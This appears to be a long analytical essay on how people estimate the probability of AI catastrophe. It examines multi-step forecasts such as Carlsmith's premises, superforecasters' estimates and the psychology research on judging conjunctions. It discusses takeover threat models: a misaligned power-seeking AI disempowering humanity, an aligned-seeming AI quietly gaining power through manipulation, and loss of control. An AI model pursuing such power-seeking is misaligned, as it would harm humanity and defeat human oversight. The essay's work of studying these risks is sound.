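Some forecasters have used long chains despite knowing about Yudkowsky's warning. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%. They defined "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already in use on a large scale. They wrote the essay for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had given estimates from about 10% to 45%.

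| By 2043, given the rows above | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.7% |
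| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admitted that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". If all ten were equal, each would have to be about 79% for the product to reach even 10%. They nevertheless thought they had avoided the usual errors, because their steps were general enough to cover many kinds of AGI and each probability was conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. In a world on track for AGI, for example, they expected companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than they do today. They also expected a higher risk of war and regulation, as governments reacted to a technology that threatened jobs and national security, so conditioning on earlier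 success lowered some of their later probabilities.

Some readers of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* thought its forecast should have allowed for AGI speeding up its own spread. In the forum discussion, one author replied that the first AGI can't help build the computers needed to train it. The forecast did allow for help from earlier systems, including narrow AI and AGI that was too expensive for most work.

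The pull towards the middle doesn't explain their low estimate either. Undoing the same 38% shrinkage as before would lower it from 0.4% to 0.24%, because the falls in the three steps below 50% would outweigh the rises in the other seven. They also had specific reasons for putting the least likely step at 16%. They thought computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than the human brain and would improve by a factor of about 100 at most within 15 years. An AGI could therefore meet the cost target only if it needed about a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. They gave an 80% chance that it would need between a ten-thousandth of the brain's computation and 10,000 times as much. A bell curve of that width on a logarithmic scale gives a 17% chance of a thousandth or less, close to their 16%.

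How much computation an AGI needs also affects how many chips the world would have to make. If AGI is cheap to run, it probably needs fewer chips, so passing the cost step should make the production step easier. The 46% estimate for production is too low unless it already includes this effect. But raising it to 100% would increase the total only to 0.9%, far below what the judges believed.

It will be years before anyone can score the forecast, but other forecasters now expect AGI much sooner. A scorecard for the essay *Situational Awareness* reports that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since*, one forecaster's median moved between 2031 and 2035 during 2024 and 2025. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a well-known forecast that estimated when AGI would arrive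 from the computing power it might need. A 2023 update to that forecast gave a median of 2043, which the review says now "feels on the late side".

These forecasts aren't directly comparable with 0.4%. An AI that could do any intellectual work might count as AGI on Metaculus long before there were enough robots and chips for it to do most of the world's work cheaply. Still, after the progress of the past three years, 60% and 40% look too low for the two software steps. Treating both of them and the cost step as certain raises the total to 10.4%. For the total to reach 50%, the other seven steps, which concern robots, factories, power plants and possible derailments, would need a typical probability of 91%.

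Allyn-Feuer and Sanders may have been too pessimistic about those as well. But their estimate depends on their beliefs about each one, so a reader who thinks the estimate is badly wrong has to say which beliefs to change.

### Bentham's Bulldog's five ways out

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used stages to argue against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He listed five things that could prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI and gave each a probability, assuming the ones before it had failed.

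| Way out, if the earlier ones fail | Chance that it works | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever builds superintelligent agents | 10% | 90% |
| Ordinary training is enough to align them | 70% | 27% |
| Better alignment methods solve the problem | 70% | 8.1% |
| People shut AI down after a near miss | 60% | 3.2% |
| AI is unable to defeat humanity | 20% | 2.6% |

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the multiple-stage fallacy and denied committing it. Max Harms, an alignment researcher who works with Yudkowsky and Soares, quotes his defence at length. Bentham's Bulldog agreed that people can make almost any event look improbable by dividing it into enough stages, but said that others forget to multiply at all. At each stage, he had explicitly assumed that the earlier ones had failed. He also thought his case differed from Silver's, because a Trump who had passed the first three stages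 would very likely pass the rest, whereas a misaligned AI that nobody had stopped might still be unable to kill everyone.

Harms accepted that reasoning in stages is sometimes useful, but replied that calling the figures conditional doesn't make them conditional. His best example is the move from ordinary training to better methods. Bentham's Bulldog's reasons for optimism about better methods include shaping an AI's drives through reinforcement learning and training it in many different environments. But ordinary training already includes such things, and the second stage matters only if ordinary training has failed. Harms suggested merging the two stages into one with a 91% chance of success. The result would be the same, since both fail 30% × 30%, or 9%, of the time, but it would be clear that the estimate relies on a 91% chance of solving alignment in time.

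Conditioning more strongly on earlier failures could raise the risk estimate a lot. Suppose the chance that better methods work fell from 70% to 40% if ordinary training failed, and the chance of a shutdown fell from 60% to 30% if both failed. The risk would then rise from 2.6% to 9.1%.

Harms also criticised a remark by Bentham's Bulldog that taking "the outside view on each step" leaves a lot of uncertainty about the argument for doom. An outside view here means a general impression of how such things usually go, without looking at the details. Harms imagined someone using it to decide that a 99% chance of surviving AI sounds reasonable for each of the next hundred years. Multiplying those chances gives about a 37% chance of surviving the century, and so a 63% chance that AI kills everyone.

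Catastrophe could also happen in other ways, such as people using an obedient AI to build a weapon, or humans gradually losing power as they compete with machines. Bentham's Bulldog's 2.6% is his estimate of the risk from misalignment alone. He counted deliberate misuse separately and put it at about 8%, three times as high. The 2.6% also allows for a 10% chance that nobody builds superintelligence, while the book's title is about what happens if someone does. Removing that step raises the figure to 2.9%.

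Harms also accused Bentham's Bulldog of choosing middling probabilities, but that charge is weaker. His estimate is low mainly because he gives three of the five steps towards catastrophe probabilities of only 30%, 30% and 40%. If he had pulled these towards 50% out of caution, his real probabilities would be even lower, and undoing the same 38% shrinkage across all five steps would lower his estimate to 1.2%. Harms thinks alignment is much more likely to fail than Bentham's Bulldog does, and they would still disagree about this if both estimated the risk in a single step.

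## What do experiments show about how people judge chains and lists of events?

People tend to overestimate the probability of a chain of events when they judge it as a whole. Yudkowsky argued that estimates made by multiplying the probabilities of separate stages come out too low. Both can be right, because people make different mistakes in the two tasks.

### Bets on bags of marbles

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Maya Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of events. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discussed her results in a 1974 article on errors of judgement, using similar bets as examples, in which marbles are drawn from a bag and each marble is put back before the next draw.

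| Bet | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| Draw a red marble from a bag that is 50% red | 50% |
| Draw red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red | 48% |
| Draw red at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red | 52% |

Most people preferred to bet on seven reds in a row rather than on the single draw, and on the single draw rather than on at least one red in seven draws. Both times they chose the bet they were less likely to win.

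Tversky and Kahneman explained this as anchoring. People start from the chance of a single draw, 90% or 10%, and don't move far enough from it, so they overestimate the probability of conjunctions and underestimate that of disjunctions. Tversky and Kahneman expected the same error outside the laboratory. They predicted that people would be too confident in plans, which succeed only if every step does, and would underestimate the risk that a complex system will fail, since a system such as a nuclear reactor can fail if any essential part does.

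The bets show the direction of the error but little about its size, because someone who overestimates the chance of winning the 48% bet by just over two percentage points would already prefer it to the 50% bet.

A vivid story can have a larger effect. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and the same suspension of relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it requires the suspension and an invasion as well. But the second group's average estimate was 0.47%, compared with 0.14% for the first group. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension that the first group may not have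 thought of.

### Judging a chain and multiplying its steps

In the bet on seven reds in a row, each draw has a 90% chance of being red, so the chance of winning is 48%. Suppose one person guesses 60% without multiplying. Another multiplies correctly but gets 21%, because they cautiously put the chance of red on each draw at 80%.

The same contrast applies to both kinds of AI risk model, if each step is fairly likely and the forecaster who multiplies understates it.

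| | Judging the whole chain at once | Multiplying understated steps |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needs every step | Risk too high | Risk too low |
| Survival needs every safeguard | Risk too low | Risk too high |

Someone who hears a plausible story of AI takeover may overestimate the risk if they don't multiply the probabilities of its steps, which is a good reason to split the story up as Carlsmith did. Soares could cite the same experiments, because if survival has many requirements, people who judge its chances as a whole will probably be too hopeful.

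The marble experiments can't show whether Carlsmith's own inputs are too low. The bag's contents fix the chance of each draw, and drawing a red marble doesn't change the chance that the next one is red. An AI forecaster has to guess the chance of each step and adjust that guess for the earlier steps, and Yudkowsky thinks people do both badly.

### Missing branches

*Fault trees* (1978), by Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, studied what happens when a list of causes is incomplete. People saw a tree of reasons why a car might not start, imagined 100 such cases, and divided the cases among the branches. The full tree had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition, other engine problems, and vandalism) and a seventh for "all other problems". Two more groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. If these groups had noticed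 the gap, they would have moved the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems".

| Tree | People | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had moved all the missing cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 93 | 7.8% | |
| Without starting system, ignition and vandalism | 29 | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Without battery, fuel system and other engine problems | 26 | 22.7% | 61.1% |

The first of these two groups moved only about a sixth of the missing cases, and the second a little over a quarter. Even experienced mechanics moved only about half.

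Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting one branch into two made people see that branch as more important. Adding detail to the tree had only small effects.

People who saw the shorter trees may reasonably have assumed that whoever drew the tree had included all the important causes, and relied on it for that reason. Russo and Kolzow tested this in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994) by varying how credible the cover story was. They also tested whether people failed to think of the missing causes or were unsure which branch a cause belonged to. They concluded that failing to think of causes was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that unclear categories made the problem worse.

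*Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than those who knew less, but still didn't adjust fully for what was missing.

These results are a reason to doubt the small allowances that modellers make for routes outside their lists. Carlsmith added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that his premises miss, and Soares allowed some chance of survival by a route he hadn't listed. If people underestimate what a list leaves out, both allowances could be too small, which would make Carlsmith's risk estimate too low and Soares's too high. But participants in the car experiment took the failure as given and judged only its cause, whereas forecasting an AI catastrophe also requires judging whether there will be a failure at all.

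### Unpacking an event

Tversky and Derek Koehler developed a theory that covers this second kind of judgement. According to *Support Theory* (1994), people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. When someone compares a hypothesis H with an alternative A, the theory gives the judged probability as

P(H rather than A) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

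where s is "support", the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for each description. Unpacking a description into specific cases usually brings more evidence to mind and so increases its support. Unpacking H therefore raises its judged probability, and unpacking A lowers it.

In one experiment, Tversky and Koehler asked 120 students about the causes of death in the United States. The students put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58% on average. But when Tversky and Koehler asked about heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the averages were 22%, 18% and 33%, which add up to 73%.

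Doctors made the same mistake in a study that Tversky and Koehler describe. The study asked 59 physicians to read about a woman with abdominal pain and judge the probabilities of possible diagnoses. Some saw a list of two diagnoses and "none of the above", to which they gave 50% on average. The others saw a list that named three more diagnoses. They gave a total of 69% to those three and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the shorter list.

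Tversky and Koehler tested the objection that people treat a named cause as a hint from the experimenter. They asked each person to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits added up to more than 100%, even though nobody could take a digit from their own number as a hint.

Suppose someone forecasting AI risk has support of 20 for catastrophe and 80 for survival, so they judge the risk to be 20%. If reading a list of routes to catastrophe raises the first number to 30, the judged risk rises to 27%. If reading a list of ways to survive instead raises the second number to 120, the judged risk falls to 14%. If they read both lists, the judged risk is 20% again. On this theory, readers of Soares's post, which describes many ways to fail, would tend to be more worried than readers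 of Bentham's Bulldog's five ways out, even if they learned nothing new from either.

Rewording Carlsmith's six premises as six defences can't change the product, but it could change how a reader judges the overall risk. Premises that form a story may make catastrophe easier to imagine, as the invasion of Poland did for the diplomatic break. The six defences split survival into separate ways for things to go well, which may make catastrophe seem less likely. The experiments dealt with cars, illnesses and causes of death, so we can only guess how strong either effect would be for AI.

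Later work found exceptions to support theory. Steven Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004 that unpacking an event into untypical examples can lower its judged probability, presumably because weak examples distract people from stronger ones. The theory also implies that when there are only two possibilities, their judged probabilities add up to 100%. Idson, Krantz and colleagues, in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, found totals both above and below 100%, and pointed to an earlier experiment with totals below 100%. If the same happens with judgments about AI, asking one group for the chance of catastrophe and another for the chance of survival could give answers that don't add up to 100%.

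A longer list doesn't always make an outcome seem more likely. The effect depends on what is on the list and whether the reader sees an equally detailed list for the alternative.

### Does breaking up a question improve forecasts?

Breaking a question into parts can help people estimate quantities. In 1975 J. Scott Armstrong and colleagues asked people for figures they were unlikely to know, such as how many rolls of Polaroid colour film Americans had used in a year. People were more accurate when they estimated the parts instead of guessing the total. But the errors in those parts can be too high or too low, and so partly cancel out. The multiple-stage fallacy is a problem when the errors are mostly in the same direction.

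More recent tests have used AI forecasters, which can answer the same question many times under different instructions. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) gave four language models 100 questions about events in late 2024 and compared 37 prompts with a plain request for a forecast. Three of the prompts told the model to break up the problem. The table gives the change in the Brier score, where a positive number means less accurate forecasts.

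| Prompt | Change in Brier score | Average forecast | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | | 45.3% | 13.4 points |
| Event decomposition | +0.007 | 46.0% | 16.7 points |
| Fermi estimate (a rough calculation from parts) | +0.008 | 45.6% | 17.2 points |
| Time decomposition | −0.008 | 43.7% | 16.2 points |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 | 47.6% | 19.9 points |

The models' Brier scores averaged between 0.21 and 0.23, so the changes for the first three prompts were small, and none was statistically significant. Only the Bayesian prompt, which asked for explicit updating on evidence, had a clear effect, and it made the forecasts worse. Splitting events into parts made the forecasts more extreme but didn't lower them on average, though it might have if the models had been multiplying long chains of cautious guesses. But most of the questions were short-term, such as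 whether a town would be warmer in a week, and don't divide naturally into six stages. The models were also much weaker than today's.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) got a better result with newer models in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. They tested decomposition, in which the AI forecasts smaller questions first, on part of a set of 1,499 questions about politics, markets, court cases and other news. It improved the Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, a statistically significant gain. The AI used its answers to the smaller questions as evidence for a final judgement and did not multiply them together. The method also involved more research on each question, which may account for some of the improvement.

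A forecaster can therefore benefit from thinking about the parts of a problem without accepting the product of their probabilities as the answer. Carlsmith's method uses that product as its estimate, so each probability after the first has to be correct conditional on the earlier steps.

In *ForecastBench* (2024), language models did significantly worse on questions that combined two events. The human forecasters weren't asked these questions, so *ForecastBench* calculated their combined forecasts from their separate answers, assuming that the events were independent. If anything, this assumption understated how well people would have done.

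Models have since improved a great deal, and AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). But about a year earlier, the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute found that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions. They seemed not to fully understand what "if" required. Experts who spoke to Alexander thought AIs were still behind top human forecasters on these questions, and the institute is developing a new benchmark to measure the gap.

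Researchers can also test whether a forecaster's answers fit together. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) tests models on pairs of events and their logical combinations, such as whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election and US growth would exceed 3.5% in 2025. As *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out, researchers can check consistency immediately but have to wait for the events to check accuracy. That makes consistency checks attractive for AI catastrophe, where waiting isn't an option. If someone's probabilities for six steps multiply to 1% but they put the overall risk at 10%, at least one of the seven numbers must be wrong, though the check doesn't show which.

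### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

The company Good Judgment employs superforecasters, people with exceptional records at predicting events. It asked them to estimate both the probability of each of Carlsmith's six premises and the overall risk. Carlsmith describes the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. The group's final medians date from May 2023.

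| By 2070, given the rows above | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product of their medians |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 72% |
| Aligned systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 41.8% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 10.4% |
| Nearly all of humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 0.5% |
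| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters assigned the first three premises, taken together, twice the probability that Carlsmith did, and the last three about one-fiftieth of his. Their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%, five times the product of their medians for the individual premises.

That gap could arise without the multiple-stage fallacy it resembles, because a group's median probabilities for each step don't have to multiply to the median of its members' products. Suppose three people give two steps probabilities of 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%, and each person multiplies correctly. The median for each step is 50%, and those medians multiply to 25%. The three people's own products are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%.

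An earlier round of the same project had a gap in the opposite direction. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters reviewed the report individually, before any group discussion. Their medians for the six premises multiply to 0.9%, while their median for the overall risk was 0.3%. If such gaps were evidence of bias in multiplying, they would suggest that it gave an answer that was too high in 2022 and too low in 2023.

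A better test compares each person's overall figure with the product of their own six answers. Seventeen of the 21 gave numbers that allow this. For 13 of them, the two agree apart from rounding. The other four were:

| Product of the person's six answers | Overall risk they gave |
|---|---|
| 0.007% | 5% |
| 0.4% | 15% |
| 2.8% | 5% |
| 16% | 12% |

The 13 people whose overall figures agreed with their products probably got those figures by multiplying, in which case the figures aren't independent judgements. Good Judgment had also asked people whether their products differed from the risk they would have given directly, and had named the multi-stage fallacy, which may have prompted some of them to check. Three of the other four gave an overall risk higher than their product, as Yudkowsky would predict, but four people are too few to establish a pattern.

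The two largest gaps may also have arisen because the forecasters forgot one of their doubts when they gave their overall figures. They had given the last premise only 6% and 10%, meaning that they doubted whether a permanent loss of human power would count as an existential catastrophe. Leaving out that premise raises their products to 0.1% and 4.1%, still well below their overall figures of 5% and 15%.

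In answer to a more direct question, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that, if AGI exists by 2070, losing control of it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2200. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, so the two answers imply a risk of about 2.4%. That is 12 times the product of the six medians, but the period is 130 years longer, so one can't attribute the whole difference to the number of steps.

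Carlsmith moved only slightly towards the superforecasters. He didn't find most of their written arguments persuasive, and he wasn't sure how far to trust their record on questions about the distant future. He also thought the last premise was largely a matter of ethics, on which he saw less reason to defer to them.

### Percentages or "1 in X"

Direct estimates also have problems, as the Forecasting Research Institute found when it surveyed 912 college graduates. It ran the survey alongside its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting competition about threats to humanity. When the graduates answered in percentages, they gave a median of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The institute then showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, including a coin toss (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn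 baby growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Median estimate by 2100 | Percentage question | "1 in X" question with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. Disagreements about AI rarely move a forecast that far.

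The second question changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which change mattered more. People may have chosen a number close to the probabilities of the rarest events on the list. One commenter suggested testing the two changes separately, by giving the same rare examples as percentages and by using the "1 in X" format with only common events. Another thought that many people want to express "possible but very unlikely" and choose whatever number conveys that in the given format.

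The institute didn't run the second version on experts or superforecasters, whose median estimates for extinction caused by AI were 3% and 0.38% in the percentage format. One of the institute's employees, speaking personally, expected a smaller effect on both groups, because experts had mostly formed their views already and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. But the effect on the public was so large that even a much smaller effect would matter. If switching format lowered the experts' median by a factor of 1,000, it would fall from 3% to about 1 in 33,000.

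Response format could also explain part of any gap between staged and direct estimates. Six staged answers of 10% multiply to one in a million. To express the same belief directly, someone would have to write 0.0001%, and few people write numbers that small when asked for a percentage. A direct estimate that is higher than the product of a person's staged answers may therefore overstate the probability they believe.

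### The record on AI progress

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared AI forecasts from the previous 18 months with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less, and only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, by a small amount. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that an AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

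The tournament's results are partly consistent with this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had known outcomes. In *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. They also overestimated progress in climate technology, so they didn't underestimate technological progress in general.

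Most of these misses were in forecasts of a single quantity, such as a test score or a company's revenue, so they aren't good examples of the multiple-stage fallacy. Todd's explanations for his own errors don't involve stages either. He had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September. In early 2025 he didn't know whether a recent acceleration would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old and new trends. He also hadn't fully appreciated that steady progress can take a score from 10% to 20% as easily as from 2% to 4%.

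Todd's findings bear most directly on Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems will be feasible by 2070. The superforecasters gave that premise 80%. If they had been certain of it and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would have risen only from 1% to 1.25%. Their estimate is low mainly because they thought that misaligned systems probably wouldn't cause a trillion dollars of damage, and that humanity would almost certainly keep control even if they did. Faster progress could make both the damage and the loss of control more likely by leaving people less time to prepare, but the size of that effect can't be estimated from past test scores and revenues.

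## What if the model has the wrong structure?

A model with the wrong structure can produce a badly wrong estimate even when every number in it is reasonable. A model that lists the conditions for catastrophe underestimates the risk if catastrophe could also happen another way. Listing the conditions for survival instead leads to an overestimate if the list omits a way to survive.

### What a list of conditions leaves out

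Let p be the chance that every condition on a list for catastrophe holds. The full risk is

risk = p × (risk if they all hold) + (1 − p) × (risk if at least one fails)

A modeller who reports p alone assumes that catastrophe is certain if all the conditions hold and impossible if any of them fails. Carlsmith's product therefore assigns no risk to the 95% of worlds where at least one premise is false. If the risk in those worlds were 5%, the total would nearly double, from 5.1% to 9.8%.

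The same arithmetic applies to a list of safeguards, with survival in place of catastrophe. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all the safeguards hold, which gives a risk of 90% if any failure leads to catastrophe. If humanity instead has a 10% chance of surviving when one or more of them fail, the chance of survival is 19% and the risk is 81%.

The most discussed omission is muddling through, in which humanity survives without a plan and without meeting all the conditions on anyone's list. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* points out that humanity got through earlier threats this way, and that many experts find it plausible for AI. The article also describes a "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how hard other people will work to prevent a disaster they can see coming. A warning usually means that something bad will happen unless people act, so a forecaster who treats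 it as a prediction leaves out the action. The United States and the Soviet Union, for example, avoided nuclear war despite their bitter rivalry. People who know a particular danger well may be less prone to this bias.

Carlsmith's list also leaves out some paths to catastrophe. Participants at a workshop on the MTAIR model imagined an AI that seems aligned and gains power legally as people hand it more and more responsibility, and a quiet coup that relies on manipulation and economic pressure. Neither has to cause the trillion dollars of damage along the way that Carlsmith's fourth premise requires. Some of their other scenarios had no power-seeking AI, only technological and social changes too fast for anyone to manage. Carlsmith never set out to cover those, so omitting them isn't a mistake, but it does mean that his figure is not an estimate of the total risk from AI.

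### Which structure fits AI?

Some argue that catastrophe is the default outcome because survival requires several things to go right. If any one of many developers could cause a catastrophe, either all of them must make their AI safe, or one must do so first and then stop the rest. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum added that there are four separate unsolved problems: giving an AI the right objective, making sure it adopts that objective, preventing misuse, and coordinating a world with many AIs and developers. On this view, solving only one or two is not enough, because a sufficiently powerful AI would find any remaining gap.

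A commenter replied that listing four unsolved problems doesn't make an argument disjunctive. The writer would have to show that each problem would probably lead to catastrophe even if people had solved the other three. Suppose each problem has an independent 50% chance of remaining unsolved. The risk is 94% if any one unsolved problem is enough to cause a catastrophe, but 34% if each unsolved problem has only a 20% chance of causing one.

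Another commenter listed some assumptions behind Soares's version: AGI can get far enough ahead of human civilisation to destroy it, early systems don't give enough warning to change the world's course, and there is no balance of power in which several strong AIs keep each other from taking over. So the argument for a disjunctive model can itself depend on several things all being true. The original writer replied that the warnings were already arriving, and that humans might have no place in a world of many superhuman AIs even if none of them took over.

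The MTAIR team traces the disagreement to beliefs about AI. Someone who expects alignment to be extremely hard, AI to improve very quickly and institutions to respond in fixed ways will see disaster as the default outcome, but someone who sees many possible responses, and can't say which ones people will use, will find any specific list of requirements for survival too strict. The team concluded that people should be uncertain about the structure itself. Participants in its workshop thought Carlsmith's model leaned towards optimism, but that replacing it with one that leaned towards pessimism would be no improvement.

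### The chance that the argument is flawed

There is a general formula for doubt about a whole argument, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, developed for risks with very low estimated probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

A risk report gives only P(X given A). In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. Together these add one in a million to the total probability, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. If the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the argument would be a much more likely explanation than bad luck.

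A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also split P(A), the probability that an argument is sound, into the product of three probabilities: that the background theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. All three matter for the safety of a particle accelerator. Anyone can check Carlsmith's multiplication in a minute, so nearly all the doubt about his estimate concerns the theory and the model.

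A 20% chance of a serious flaw in the argument seems more realistic for forecasts of a technology that doesn't exist yet. The table shows how this affects a range of estimates for two readers who would assume different risks if they had to discard the argument.

| Risk according to the argument | Result if the fallback is 10% | Result if the fallback is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
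| 5% | 6% | 14% |
| 90% | 74% | 82% |
| 99% | 81% | 89% |

A reader who would put the risk at 10% without the argument should raise the 0.1% estimate to about 2%. The same reader should cut the 99% estimate to 81%, which raises the chance of survival from 1% to 19%. Doubt about an argument therefore moves the estimate towards what the reader would believe without it, whether that is higher or lower.

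Ord and colleagues note that correcting for a possible flaw in the model hardly changes moderate estimates, perhaps turning 10% into 10.001%. That is true when the chance of a flaw is tiny. But if Carlsmith's model has a 20% chance of being flawed, and we would put the risk at 50% if it were, his 5% estimate rises to 14%.

The formula applies only to estimates that assume the argument is sound. Soares's "above 90%" already allows for the possibility that his whole model is wrong. A reader who trusts his judgement and then lowers the estimate for model error would count the same doubt twice.

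A second, independent argument can reduce the doubt. If each argument has a 20% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are is 4%. But as the MTAIR team points out, arguments about AI risk usually share many assumptions, so the number of arguments supporting a conclusion is weak evidence for it.

### Averaging over structures

Someone who can't choose between two structures can average their answers, weighting each by the chance that it is right. If a conjunctive model gives a risk of 5%, a disjunctive one gives 90%, and the two seem equally likely to be right, the risk is

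0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 90% = 47.5%

This is the method that the Reactor Safety Study should have used for its control rods.

| Weight on the conjunctive model | Average risk | Average risk if the conjunctive model gave 10% instead of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13.5% | 18% |
| 75% | 26.3% | 30% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 50% |
| 25% | 68.8% | 70% |
| 10% | 81.5% | 82% |

With equal weights, doubling the conjunctive model's estimate adds only 2.5 percentage points to the average. Moving a quarter of the total weight from one model to the other changes the average by more than 21 points. Years of work on Carlsmith's six inputs could therefore change the average less than a rough judgement about how likely his structure is to be right.

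Before averaging the two figures, the modeller has to check that they describe the same event. Carlsmith's 5% covers only the period up to 2070 and Soares's figure doesn't stop there, so a plain average would mix a disagreement about structure with a difference in time frame.

### Where the weights could come from

Bayesian model averaging weights each model by how well it has predicted past events. In weather forecasting, it has produced narrower and better-calibrated ranges than simply pooling the models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends considering the technique for AI.

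Weather forecasters can check their models every day, but the catastrophes in AI risk models have never happened. A modeller could still test the two structures against earlier events if their predictions about those events differed. Suppose the chance of some warning sign appearing by 2030 was 20% under the conjunctive model and 60% under the disjunctive one. If the sign appeared, equal weights on the two models would become 25% and 75%, and the average risk would rise from 47.5% to 69%. If it didn't, the weights would become 67% and 33%, and the average would fall to 33%. Neither Carlsmith nor Soares attached predictions like that to his list, so a serious accident, for example, could be read as a step towards catastrophe or as the lesson that prevents one.

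The MTAIR model includes several outside views in addition to Carlsmith's premises. Some are reassuring, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom and of technological revolutions. Another is the alarming view that humans came to dominate other species because of their intelligence and may be about to create something more intelligent. Users decide how much weight to give each outside view, and how much to give all of them together relative to Carlsmith's model. Based on judgement rather than a calculation, the workshop participants suggested weighting the two equally, which gave the outside views more influence than the default setting did.

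Equal weighting still involves a judgement, because the weights depend on how many models someone includes. If a modeller adds a second disjunctive model that also gives 90%, and weights all three equally, the average rises from 47.5% to 61.7%, even though nothing about AI has changed. Two models that share most of their assumptions should together get only slightly more weight than one of them would get alone.

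Jackson and colleagues think a set of models can be useful even if nobody agrees on how to weight them. Two models may give very different totals and still rank the possible precautions in the same order, and that ranking is often what a decision-maker needs. If the models rank the precautions differently, comparing them can show which structural assumption is responsible.

### A race between alignment and catastrophe

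Carlsmith's model doesn't include when each step happens, only whether it does. It also leaves out the possibility that people solve alignment while the later steps are still under way. Froolow's later model adds dates.

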